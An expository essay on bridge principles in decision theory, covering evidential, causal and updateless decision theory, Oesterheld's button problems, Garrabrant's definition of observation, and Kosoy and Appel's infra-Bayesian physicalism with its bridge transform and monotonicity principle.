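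A commenter on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* describes a formal model that seems to treat every change of physics as translation. The agent starts with an innate model of reality that already contains its bridge, and maps every later hypothesis onto that model. It never has to replace the bridge, but it has to find the right mapping. If the robot's innate model contained only wires and voltages, the robot would still have to work out whether to map the changed pigment in its new photochemical sensor onto a high voltage or a low one.

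## How choices depend on the bridge principle

A bridge principle affects which worlds an agent considers possible, as well as how it interprets its sensor data. If the principle implies that nobody in some world receives the agent's data, the agent will rule that world out and ignore the effects its actions would have there. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that the two standard theories of rational choice both depend on a bridge principle for this reason, and doubted that anyone could find the right one.

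### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects have the highest expected utility. The evidential theory weights each world model h by P(h | o, a), so the action a counts as evidence about the world along with the observation o. The causal theory uses P(h | o), because an action cannot change what is already the case.

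The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000.

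Everitt and colleagues also describe a case in which evidential decision theory looks worse. A parasite makes people fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant but would also be evidence of infection, so the theory recommends against it. Causal decision theory recommends petting the kitten, because petting it cannot cause the infection.

Both theories need to know which world models are compatible with o. Oesterheld's example has five, h₁ to h₅, each with a prior probability of 1/5. There are no agents at all in h₁ and h₂, and no agent in h₃ receives o. In h₄ and h₅, exactly one agent receives it. The observation therefore rules out the first three models and leaves

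P(h₄ | o) = P(h₅ | o) = (1/5)/(2/5) = 1/2

Suppose the agent that receives o takes action a₁ in h₄ and a₂ in h₅. Then P(h₄ | o, a₁) = 1 and P(h₅ | o, a₂) = 1. If h₄ is the better world, evidential decision theory recommends a₁. Causal decision theory leaves both probabilities at 1/2 and evaluates each action only by what it would cause in each world.

The example stipulates which worlds contain an agent that receives o, but an agent would have to work this out from a physical description. Suppose h₃ contains a machine that runs the agent's program and stores its bits as patches of magnetism. Under a physical bridge principle about voltages, h₃ contains no observation. Under a functional bridge principle, it may contain one, and then h₃, h₄ and h₅ each get a probability of 1/3. Oesterheld grants that some cases are easy, such as a world containing only rocks, but sees no general method for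 identifying which worlds contain such an agent.

### Two button problems

Oesterheld uses two small problems to show how much an agent's choice can depend on its bridge principle. In *One Button Per Agent*, two similar agents with the same goals are in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility and agent 2's creates −50. You know that agent 1 counts as you, in the sense that your observations are agent 1's under your bridge principle. You have to decide whether to press your button.

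If agent 2 also counts as you, you might be either agent. If you think the two equally likely, causal decision theory gives pressing an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5. If agent 2 does not count as you, you must be agent 1, and pressing causes a gain of 1. Evidential decision theory recommends against pressing in both cases, provided that your pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses by more than 0.02, which requires only a weak correlation between the agents' choices. If they always choose alike, your pressing is evidence that both agents press, for a total of −49.

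In *One Button Per World*, the two agents are in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. The button in world 1 creates 1 unit and the button in world 2 creates −50 units. You know that the agent in world 1 counts as you. If the agent in world 2 does not, your observation rules out world 2, so even evidential decision theory recommends pressing.

The table gives the expected utility of pressing, assuming that the two worlds have equal priors and that the agents always choose alike. Not pressing has a utility of 0.

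| Problem | Theory | If the second agent counts as you | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | Evidential | −49 | −49 |
| One Button Per Agent | Causal | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per World | Evidential | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per World | Causal | −24.5 | +1 |

### When the bridge is uncertain

An agent that holds its bridge as a hypothesis can give it a probability. In *One Button Per World*, let q be the probability that the second agent counts as you. World 1 then gives your observation a probability of 1, and world 2 gives it a probability of q. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives world 1 a probability of 1/(1 + q) and world 2 a probability of q/(1 + q), so the expected utility of pressing is

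(1 − 50q)/(1 + q)

This is positive only if q is below 0.02. It is about +0.50 when q is 0.01, −3.6 when q is 0.1, and −16 when q is 0.5. Leaving the button alone is therefore the better choice even if you are fairly confident that the second agent is someone else.

Suppose the light-sensor robot faces this problem, and the agent in world 2 runs the robot's program on a kind of hardware the robot has never used. Assume the same invented description lengths as before. If the robot has used four kinds of hardware, it is almost certain that the functional rule is false, so it presses the button. After it switches successfully to a fifth kind of sensor hardware, it gives the functional rule a probability of 0.5 and refuses to press.

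The calculation also makes the observation evidence for the broader bridge, raising that bridge's probability from q to 2q/(1 + q), or from 0.1 to about 0.18, for example. This happens because the observation occurs in both worlds under the broader bridge but in only one under the narrower bridge. The result is suspicious, because a bridge so loose that every possible observation occurs somewhere in every world would never conflict with the data. To avoid favouring such bridges, an agent has to use the probability that it will itself receive o, not just the probability that anyone will. The agent needs a locator to calculate that probability.

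How an agent divides its belief among its possible locations can affect its choices too. If you use causal decision theory in *One Button Per Agent*, you could assign probability q to the case in which both agents count as you, and split that probability evenly between them. Pressing is then worth 1 − 25.5q, and you should press if q is below about 0.039. If you instead weight each agent by the probability that it counts as you, agent 1 has weight 1 and agent 2 has weight q, and the threshold is 0.02 again.

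### Being someone else's prediction

Oesterheld points out that *One Button Per Agent* is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) develop this idea in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. A one-in-a-thousand chance of being the simulation would be enough.

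Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation, if identification should depend only on a thing's behavioural or functional properties. This is a very broad functional bridge principle. They prove that, in a wide class of problems, an agent with suitable beliefs about who it might be can follow causal decision theory and still act on the policy it would have chosen in advance. The method requires the rest of the world to depend continuously on the agent's policy, so it does not cover every case.

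These beliefs may be poor guides to anything except the choice. In one example, Dorothea has a twin who reasons much as she does and who makes the same decision twice. If Dorothea models the twin as running three simulations of her each time, she gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. But she could equally well model the twin as running four each time and ignoring one. Her probability of being a simulation then rises to 8/9, while the policies that causal decision theory permits stay the same. Dorothea has no basis in the problem for choosing between these figures if she wants to predict what she will see next.

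### A fictional copy in every world

One might match physical processes with algorithms by their output, so that a process counts as you to the extent that its output correlates with yours. Oesterheld likes the direction of this idea but thinks it fails as a bridge principle. Merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of putting a list in order, always produce the same output but by quite different steps. If observations depend on the steps, two processes with correlated output may have different observations.

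His own proposal uses the correlations without a bridge principle. The agent adds a fictional copy of itself, with no physical effects, to every world model and pretends to be that copy. He calls this copy a logical zombie, a term he takes from Benja Fallenstein. Since the copy is in every world, the agent never has to decide which worlds contain it. The agent then applies evidential decision theory, treating the copy's choice as evidence about what happens in the physical world.

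In the five-world example, the agent no longer rules out h₁, h₂ or h₃. But if nothing in those worlds varies with the copy's choice, they add the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so they don't affect the decision. In *One Button Per Agent*, the copy's pressing would be evidence that both agents press, so the copy refrains.

Under this proposal, the agent never presses the button in *One Button Per World*. Oesterheld says that this holds even if the second world very obviously contains no implementation of the agent's theory. The agent gives up a certain gain to avoid a loss in a world where, on any ordinary view, it does not exist. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and concedes that the proposal might be "a very wrong approach" because it identifies the agent with fictions instead of its real instances. He wonders whether it would be more reasonable to use ordinary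 evidential decision theory with a generous bridge principle, which counts anything that could be you as you.

Causal decision theory cannot use the fictional copy, because the copy has no physical effects and the theory would therefore rate all its actions equally. A causal decision theorist would have to redefine causation so that the copy's choice "logically causes" the choices of physical agents.

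### Updateless decision theory

The computer scientist Wei Dai commented that an existing theory already did this. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had described what became updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent is an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Its world models are programs, some of which run S as a subroutine. For each possible output, the agent works out how those programs would run if S returned that output for X, and it picks the output that leads to the best results overall. The agent never uses X to set any program's probability to zero.

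Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in the same year. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is always right. An agent that would pay has an expected balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and one that would refuse has $100. An updateless agent pays. According to the online entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either standard theory refuse once the coin has landed heads, though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

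The theory can still reproduce the effect of learning. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and S predicts the colour of each ball as someone draws it. S aims for the best average score over all possible orders of drawing. After one red ball, the best output is a probability of 4/9 for red, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. S reaches this answer by comparing whole policies, without discarding the orders that begin with white.

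Oesterheld agreed that the two approaches are close, but replied that updateless decision theory had no full formal specification. Dai's theory relies on a "mathematical intuition" to work out the consequences of each output, and he describes logical uncertainty as an open problem. The bridge problem seems to remain in this unspecified part of the theory. In the coin example, the world is a few lines of code that call S by name, so finding the agent is trivial. A simulation of particles contains no such line, so to work out what would happen if S returned a certain output, the agent has to know which physical processes depend on what S returns.

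In a discussion of Bensinger's posts, Dai argued that reducing one problem to another that needs solving anyway counts as solving it, and suggested that a preprocessor could turn an updateless agent's sensory data into a digital format. Another participant replied that Dai had reduced only one aspect of the problem to something unsolved, and asked how the agent would cope with a new sensor. A preprocessor would be enough for a robot that only has to act on a 1 once it arrives, but a robot deciding whether to accept a photochemical sensor needs a bridge to predict which states of the pigment will deliver a 1 to its program. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to provide this bridge by working out which computations a physical world runs.

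Updateless choice can also harm an agent that has good evidence about its situation. The online post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case with two transparent boxes, in which the agent can see a live bomb in the left one. The right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would choose right. Functional decision theory, a relative of Dai's theory, recommends taking the left box. An agent with this policy almost never sees a bomb, so it almost always saves $100, but it is blown up in the rare case where it does see one.

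### Observation as a limit on what a choice can affect

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, defines observation without referring to sensors or data. The definition starts with a finite set of possible worlds, each described by the values of several factors, with exactly one world for every combination of values. For instance, a coin that can land heads or tails and an agent that can press or not press give four worlds. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors needed to work out its value, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors.

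Let A be the agent's options, W everything the agent cares about, and E some event. Then A observes E with respect to W if

1. A is orthogonal to whether E occurs, and
2. A is orthogonal to W, given that E does not occur.

An agent can safely choose as if E were true, provided that its choice has no effect on whether E happens and makes no difference to anything the agent cares about if E doesn't happen. E may still be false, and "observing" E in this sense is different from receiving a datum.

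Suppose the light-sensor robot has a perfect sensor, and let A be its choice of what to do if it receives a 1. A has no effect on whether it is day. At night the robot receives a 0, so A has no effect then. Both conditions hold whether a wire or a pigment carries the signal, so the robot observes that it is day. If the sensor sometimes returned a 1 at night, A could waste energy in the dark, and the second condition would fail. The robot would then observe that the bit is 1, but not that it is day.

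In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million in one of them only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take just that box. Whether the million is there depends on what the agent would do on seeing it, so the definition's first condition fails. Garrabrant concludes that the agent cannot be said to observe the contents of the box, although it is looking straight at them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice does not affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But the choice does affect the agent's money when the coin lands tails, so the second condition fails and the agent does not observe heads.

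With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take one box gets $1,000,000, and an agent that would take both finds the million missing and gets $1,000. Schwarz (2018) nevertheless argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both is rational, because an agent that can see the contents is certain to get $1,000 more by doing so. He accepts that people who irrationally take one box usually end up richer. Garrabrant's definition will not persuade him, because it treats the choice as affecting the prediction, and he denies that the agent should choose on that basis.

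The definition also presupposes much of what a bridge principle has to provide, because someone has to specify which part of the world is the agent's choice and which factors it shares with other things. In *One Button Per World*, let E be the event that world 1 is actual. If one factor determines what both agents do, the choice makes a difference in world 2, so the agent does not observe E and should not press. If the agents' choices are separate factors, the agent does observe E and can press. This replaces the question of whether the second agent counts as you with the question of whether the two choices share a factor. The new question may be easier to investigate, because an experimenter can check whether two systems respond alike, but the physics does not specify the set of factors. Garrabrant presents these applications as speculative and suggests that an agent might use orthogonality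 as a simplifying assumption that is only approximately true.

### Is the right choice relative to a bridge?

Oesterheld suspects that statements about which algorithm a physical process implements cannot be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them. A commenter concluded that there can be no objectively correct decision theory either, since even which agents exist would not be an objective matter. Oesterheld agreed that the bridge problem implies some relativism about decision theory. He added that choices are relative anyway, because they depend on priors and goals that nobody can justify from nothing. The commenter answered that a starting point can be correct even if nobody can prove it, as with the principle that a statement cannot be both true and false. That is a fair point about proof, but Oesterheld doubts that there is any fact for a bridge principle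 to be correct about.

MacAskill (2019) makes a similar argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision algorithm gave a different output. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain that one function can have many instances, whose outputs would all change together. MacAskill objects that if there is no fact about which processes are instances of the algorithm, the theory's advice is "deeply indeterminate". The theory also lacks an account of what would be true if a function had an output that it cannot have, a gap Kocurek examines in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*.

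MacAskill's objection about implementation is serious, but the button problems suggest that it also applies to the older evidential and causal decision theories. In *One Button Per World*, the recommendations of both theories change when the bridge principle changes. The objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer either of them to functional decision theory, although the problem may arise less often for them.

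Many choices do not depend on the bridge. If the button in world 2 created −0.5 instead of −50, pressing would be worth +0.25 even if the second agent certainly counted as you, so pressing would be the better choice under every bridge.

Where the advice differs, it matters whether the facts about implementation are unknown or do not exist. If they are unknown, q is an ordinary probability, and a choice based on it is no more relative than a doctor's choice of treatment before a diagnosis is certain. If there are no such facts, q cannot be the probability that a bridge is true, but it might express how much the agent cares about what happens in each world. This would fit Dai's theory, which describes an agent partly by the list of programs it cares about. Two agents could then disagree about the button without either being mistaken about the world.

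This kind of relativism seems hard to accept for *One Button Per World* itself. Suppose the agent in world 2 adopts the narrow bridge, on which only the agent in world 1 can receive o. It receives o, infers that it is in world 1, presses the button and gets −50. Its bridge has led to a false prediction, just as a rule about volts does when a pigment delivers a 1, so the narrow bridge is wrong for at least one agent that might use it. This argument assumes that the agent in world 2 really receives data and reasons from them, so it helps much less with a predictor's brief calculation, which may end before anything in it could discover a mistake.

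## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: asking which computations the world runs

Whether the agent in world 2 receives any data depends on whether something in that world runs its program. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that starts from this question. It is the most developed attempt to replace a separate bridge for every agent and every kind of hardware with one general formula. The formula, called the bridge transform, is applied to a joint hypothesis about physics and computation and gives the computations that the physical world runs. An agent that knows its own source code can then look for its program among them.

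### The complaint about bridge rules

The laws of physics give no observer a special place, so an agent that models the world from outside, as AIXI does, has to add bridge rules to them. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws. Solomonoff induction would still learn them quickly, but the time a practical learner needs can grow much faster than the description length. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right password has twice as many possibilities to try for each extra bit, so a 20-bit password takes about half a million tries on average.

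Bridge rules can also make absurd hypotheses look reasonable. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview, Kosoy gives Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI now considers the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. For an outside agent, this exception adds only a few bits, because "all the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of observations. In terms of fields, it would require a long description of one particular camera.

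An outside agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat that existence as evidence for a theory, such as evolution, that explains it. The agent could also be manipulated by intelligent beings in another universe, who might simulate its surroundings and record its data somewhere easy to describe, such as in the spins of electrons. If that made the bridge 100 bits shorter, the agent would think it 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable that it was in the simulation, other things being equal. The simulators could then feed it a false prediction that led it to do something irreversible in the real world. This scenario is very speculative, but it follows from penalising each hypothesis for the length of its bridge.

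### Sets of probabilities

An agent inside the world cannot hold a complete description of it, because the world contains the agent and much else. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that no prior can treat every environment as possible. The agent's hypotheses may therefore not include the true environment, in which case the usual guarantees about Bayesian learning fail.

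Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. Suppose an agent receives a string of bits and has a rule for the even-numbered ones but knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. Kosoy tells Filan that if only a third of the odd bits are 1s, the mismatch can stop the agent from learning the rule for the even bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for the even bits and include every possible distribution for the odd ones.

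The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. If the light-sensor robot knows only that the probability of daylight is between 0.4 and 0.9, opening its panel has an expected value between −0.2 and +0.8, so it leaves the panel shut. The agent is less pessimistic than this suggests, because it still has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one.

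### The bridge transform

The theory uses two sets, both finite in its basic version. Each element y of the set Γ assigns an output to every program the agent is considering. One y might assign 63 to the program that multiplies 7 by 9, while another assigns 42. An agent that has not calculated the product has to consider both. The set Φ contains the possible physical states or histories of the world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, described in terms of particles, fields or tiles.

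A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computations and the physical world. It is a set of weightings on pairs (y, x), where y specifies the outputs of computations and x is a physical state. A weighting is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. Θ must be closed and convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. It must also include any weighting that is less than or equal to some member everywhere.

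The transform adds a third item, a subset α of Γ, which contains the output assignments that the physical facts leave open. If every y in α gives the same output for a program, the world runs that program. If some give 63 for 7 × 9 and others give 42, then nothing physical depends on the answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that in such a world nobody has ever done the calculation in their head or on a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

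The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of weightings w on triples (y, α, x). A weighting w belongs to Br(Θ) exactly when

1. w gives positive weight only to triples in which y is in α, and
2. pr χ (s × id)∗ w ∈ Θ, for every function s from Γ to Γ.

The second condition applies three operations from right to left. First, (s × id)∗ moves the weight on each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x), which changes the programs' outputs but leaves α and x unchanged. Then χ discards the weight on any triple whose new output assignment is not in α. Finally, pr drops α and adds up the weights on each remaining pair. The result must be in Θ.

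We may change the outputs of programs in any way that the physical facts leave open, and the hypothesis must still permit the result. If changing a program's output while keeping the physical state fixed would contradict the hypothesis, then the physical state determines that output, and the world runs the program.

### One program and one physical bit

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one physical bit, so Γ and Φ are both {0, 1}. One hypothesis is that the bit copies the program's output, so the only possible (output, bit) pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The other is that the bit is always 1, whatever the program outputs, so the possible pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each hypothesis contains every weighting on its two pairs.

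Suppose the output and the physical bit are both 1. Either α is {1}, which means the world runs the program, or α is {0, 1}, which means it doesn't. We test these two possibilities by changing the output to 0.

| Triple before the change | After the change | If the bit copies | If the bit ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, {1}, 1), program runs | χ discards the weight | Possible | Possible |
| (1, {0, 1}, 1), program doesn't run | The weight moves to the pair (0, 1) | Impossible | Possible |

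The copying hypothesis rules out an output of 0 with a physical bit of 1, so under that hypothesis the world must run the program. The ignoring hypothesis allows the program not to run, but it also allows the program to run, which causes a problem later.

The transform gives the same result for a bit that inverts the output as for one that copies it, because the bit's value determines the output in both cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0. But an agent that is unsure whether its hardware copies or inverts the output must keep the two possibilities as separate hypotheses. If it mixed them half and half into one hypothesis, the physical bit would carry no information about the output. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis before combining the results according to the prior.

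Suppose a physical bit depends only partly on a program's output, matching it with probability 0.9. This is equivalent to copying the output with probability 0.8 and otherwise tossing a fair coin, since 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest possible probability that the program doesn't run is the overlap between the bit's distributions under the two possible outputs, which here is 0.2.

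The example also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. With a single distribution, the transform counts nearly every program as always running. If a Bayesian is certain that the output is 1, changing it to 0 contradicts the hypothesis, so the transform counts the program as running even if the physical bit doesn't depend on the output. Giving each output a probability of 0.5 doesn't help, because a function s that sends both outputs to 0 would raise the probability of 0 to 1, which also contradicts the hypothesis.

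### How the agent finds itself

Let G be the agent's source code and h a history of its actions and observations. G(h) is the action that the code outputs when given h. For each h, the agent includes the program that computes G(h) in Γ. (A program can obtain its own source code by quining, a standard trick.) If the world runs G on h, then the agent exists in that world and observes h.

For the light-sensor robot, one program computes the code's response to a 1 and another its response to a 0, and each outputs "open" or "leave shut". In the robot's daylight hypothesis, the panel opens or stays shut according to the response to a 1. Changing that response without moving the panel would contradict the hypothesis, so the world runs the robot on a 1. It doesn't run the robot on a 0, because that response could change without contradicting anything. In the night hypothesis, the panel depends on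 the response to a 0 instead. Like an updateless agent, the robot chooses a whole policy in advance, so it keeps the night hypothesis even after receiving a 1. But its response to a 1 has no effect on the panel at night, so only the daylight hypothesis bears on how it should respond to a 1.

The agent's source code locates it in the world, so no coordinates are needed. This agent starts out knowing that it is whatever runs G, while an outside agent has to learn from its data that it is a robot and not some clump of dust in space. The number of copies therefore doesn't matter. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine two servers running the same program in different rooms, then in the same room, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. In this theory the world either runs G on h or it doesn't, so a robot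 with a larger chip gets no extra weight, though it would under Finney's assumption.

Kosoy and Appel depart from updateless decision theory in one respect. Their agent takes responsibility for its response to h only if the world also runs the agent on every earlier stage of h. Without this condition, the agent would have to choose on behalf of any copy that someone might start up with invented memories. It could then never trust its memory, and so could never learn.

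### Many realisers, one rule

The definition of the bridge transform does not refer to what the physical states are made of, so renaming the states in Φ one for one does not change which programs run. A voltage on a wire, a change in a pigment and a patch of magnetism can all realise the robot's observation of a 1, provided that what happens next depends on the code's response to a 1. The robot does not need to list these states or to have encountered them before.

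The level of detail often makes no difference either. Suppose the robot describes its chip in terms of electrons instead of voltages, and the electrons' positions depend on its program only through the voltages. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform then identifies the same computations as running under either description.

But the robot still has to know how the physical world depends on its program. Filan asks how much work it takes to specify this, and Kosoy answers that the agent starts with a prior that allows any connection between physics and computation, then narrows it down with evidence. For instance, a person who types a program into a computer believes that the number on the screen will be the program's output. Similarly, before the robot accepts a photochemical sensor, it needs reason to believe that daylight will make the new unit run its code on a 1 rather than a 0. That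 belief was part of the old bridge principle and is now part of Θ. The transform adds a single standard for what counts as running a program, which applies to every Θ.

The standard is loose in some ways. If the agent knows that merge sort and insertion sort always give the same output, a world that runs one of them also counts as running the other. Someone who thinks observations depend on the steps of a computation would have to add programs to Γ that output the intermediate steps.

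### What the agent cares about

The theory measures results by a loss L, which the agent tries to keep low. L(y, α) depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the world runs, but never directly on the physical state x. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the weightings in the transformed hypothesis in which its code follows π, and finds the worst expected loss among them:

loss of π = max Σ w(y, α) L(y, α)

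It then chooses the policy for which this figure is lowest.

The robot's goal is defined over Γ rather than the physical state of its battery, which may seem odd for a robot that wants energy. But Γ stays the same when the agent changes its physical theory, whereas each hypothesis has its own Φ. A goal about volts would mean nothing in a theory without volts, and translating it from one theory to another would take another bridge rule, with all the same problems.

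An agent that cares only about itself can assign a low loss to worlds that run its code on pleasant histories. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and a program that calculates how a world obeying that theory develops. Its loss is low if the real world runs that program on a history with plenty of diamonds. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells much like Cai's, so Cai's designers could define their goal about grey tiles this way.

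The drawback is that the agent cannot tell a thing from a simulation of it. Kosoy agrees with Filan that such an agent would see no difference in value between a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one. A mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for three months under Kosoy's mentorship published a mostly critical assessment in 2023. He or she was also uncomfortable that the agent would not mind if the moments of a person's life ran a thousand years apart on different computers, or even to some extent in the wrong order. These are objections to computationalism about value, which is a much stronger commitment than a robot needs to predict its next bit.

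### The monotonicity principle

In the example of the ignoring bit, the transform could not rule out that the program was running, and the same is true in general. If Br(Θ) permits a triple (y, α, x), it also permits any triple with a smaller α that still contains y. A smaller α means that more programs are running, so the agent can be certain that a program runs, but never that it doesn't.

Suppose the agent can build a machine that sets a physical bit to a program's output. If it doesn't build the machine, the bit doesn't depend on the program. The table gives the worst-case loss of each choice for two agents with opposite preferences.

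| Agent | Builds the machine | Doesn't build it |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 if the program doesn't run | 0 | 1 |
| Loses 1 if the program runs | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants the program to run has a reason to build the machine, but an agent that wants to prevent it from running has no reason to refrain, because in the worst case the program is running anyway. An agent of this kind must therefore treat running more computations as never worse than running fewer, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world never makes things worse overall, however miserable its inhabitants.

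The 2021 theory allows this odd result because a description in terms of fields might leave out some finer structure, and programs might be running in that structure. Kosoy and Appel wanted the transform to only ever narrow down the possibilities when an agent moves to a more detailed physics. The same feature means that the original transform can't rule out the claim that a rock runs every program, though it doesn't imply that the rock runs, say, WordStar.

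*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, by the same critic, describes an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so for all it knows, the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of people suffering in the same way. If additional identical copies of an experience make things little or no worse, one more victim hardly counts. The ice cream is good, so the agent assumes that no hidden copies of it exist. This one therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the deal.

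The post argues that any infra-Bayesian agent, physicalist or not, will reason this way if it discounts repeated experiences. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires a hypothesis on which anything might be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this for mathematical reasons, but other infra-Bayesian agents need not. Kosoy's reply seems right, since a hypothesis can contain a law that limits how bad the unobserved parts of the world are, but it does not answer the objection to the 2021 theory.

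Kosoy and Appel acknowledged the problem from the beginning and listed several possible responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, what looks like a preference for death over suffering may really be a belief that death may not be the end, or perhaps we should accept the principle. They also suggested that the principle might do little harm in practice. An agent would usually have no incentive to create a separate miserable world, and if its only options were to destroy everything or do something even worse, something had probably gone terribly wrong already. Kosoy has also argued that an agent that creates suffering gives up the chance to create happiness in its place. The critic still objected that an agent that had already produced all the ordinary pleasures might go on to produce the joy of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, and would not count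 the torture as a loss.

Kosoy later proposed another solution, the "transcartesian" agent, which treats its user as a privileged observer and defines its loss by what the user does and observes. Such a loss can treat anything as bad. But each hypothesis must then specify which physical states correspond to the user's observations, so the agent again needs a bridge rule, with the usual penalty for its length.

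### The 2025 revision

In 2023 the critic considered the theory a failure because he saw no way to remove monotonicity without replacing the whole machinery. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes it with a fairly small change, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It renames the original formula the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative transform starts from the maximal weightings in Br(Θ), in which the sets α are as large as the hypothesis permits and as few programs run as possible. It then adds only what is needed to satisfy the consistency condition on changed outputs and make the result closed and convex.

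The answer for the copying bit is the same as before. For the ignoring bit, the conservative transform keeps α = {0, 1} and drops α = {1}, so the program definitely doesn't run. In the table above, the agent that dislikes the program now leaves the machine unbuilt, with a loss of 0. An agent with several copies also no longer has to judge its situation only by the best-off copy, as it had to in 2021.

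The revision loses some of the desirable properties that had led to monotonicity. In a world with only one possible physical state and a program that outputs 0 or 1, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running if the agent has no idea what the output is. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, while its physics stays the same, the transform implies that the program is running. More information has therefore introduced a possibility that the agent had excluded. Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly right about learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one isn't.

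### Whose hypothesis?

This example casts doubt on whether the transform's output is a fact about the world. In both versions, if a hypothesis includes a claim about a program's output, the transform counts that claim as settled by the physical world. Two agents with the same physics but different mathematical knowledge could therefore disagree about which programs are running.

Kosoy and Appel have a partial answer. An agent's memory is part of the physical world, so once the agent has learned a program's output, something physical does depend on that output. Anyone who knows that the agent is rational and knows what it has learned should agree. Kosoy and Appel hope to turn this into a theorem about when physicalist agents must agree, but have not done so. The answer also covers only knowledge that an agent has acquired, not an assumption about a program's output that was built into the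 prior by mistake.

A reader of the original theory asked what the physical states contribute, since the loss doesn't depend on them and the agent drops Φ after applying the transform. The reader suggested that the agent might as well start with beliefs about which programs run. Kosoy conceded that the theory could perhaps be rewritten without Φ, though not without the bridge transform. But the agent needs a prior, and we expect physical theories to be simple. A world with a short set of laws might run an enormous variety of programs, and a direct list of those programs would be very long.

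The critic still doubted that the hypotheses would be short, because each has to include beliefs about the outputs of programs and about how these outputs affect the physical world. Kosoy replies that any agent with limited computing power needs beliefs about computations it hasn't finished, so physicalism doesn't add this requirement. That is a fair reply about the outputs, but it is less convincing about their connection with physics, which now contains what the old bridge specified. Nobody has yet calculated how many bits that connection takes for a realistic agent.

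### From definitions to a working agent

The critic also found the theory extremely hard to use. Its basic objects are sets of distributions over sets of sets, and he reported that even the simplest toy examples were hard to calculate. He advised newcomers to attempt their own solution before spending months on this one, because the theory had many definitions but few proven advantages over AIXI.

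Kosoy and Appel translate the beliefs of an ordinary agent, one with a clear boundary between itself and its environment, into a physicalist hypothesis. They prove that if nothing else in the world simulates the agent, then under this hypothesis the world runs the agent's code on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same expected loss as before the translation. The physicalist theory therefore agrees with the standard one in these cases.

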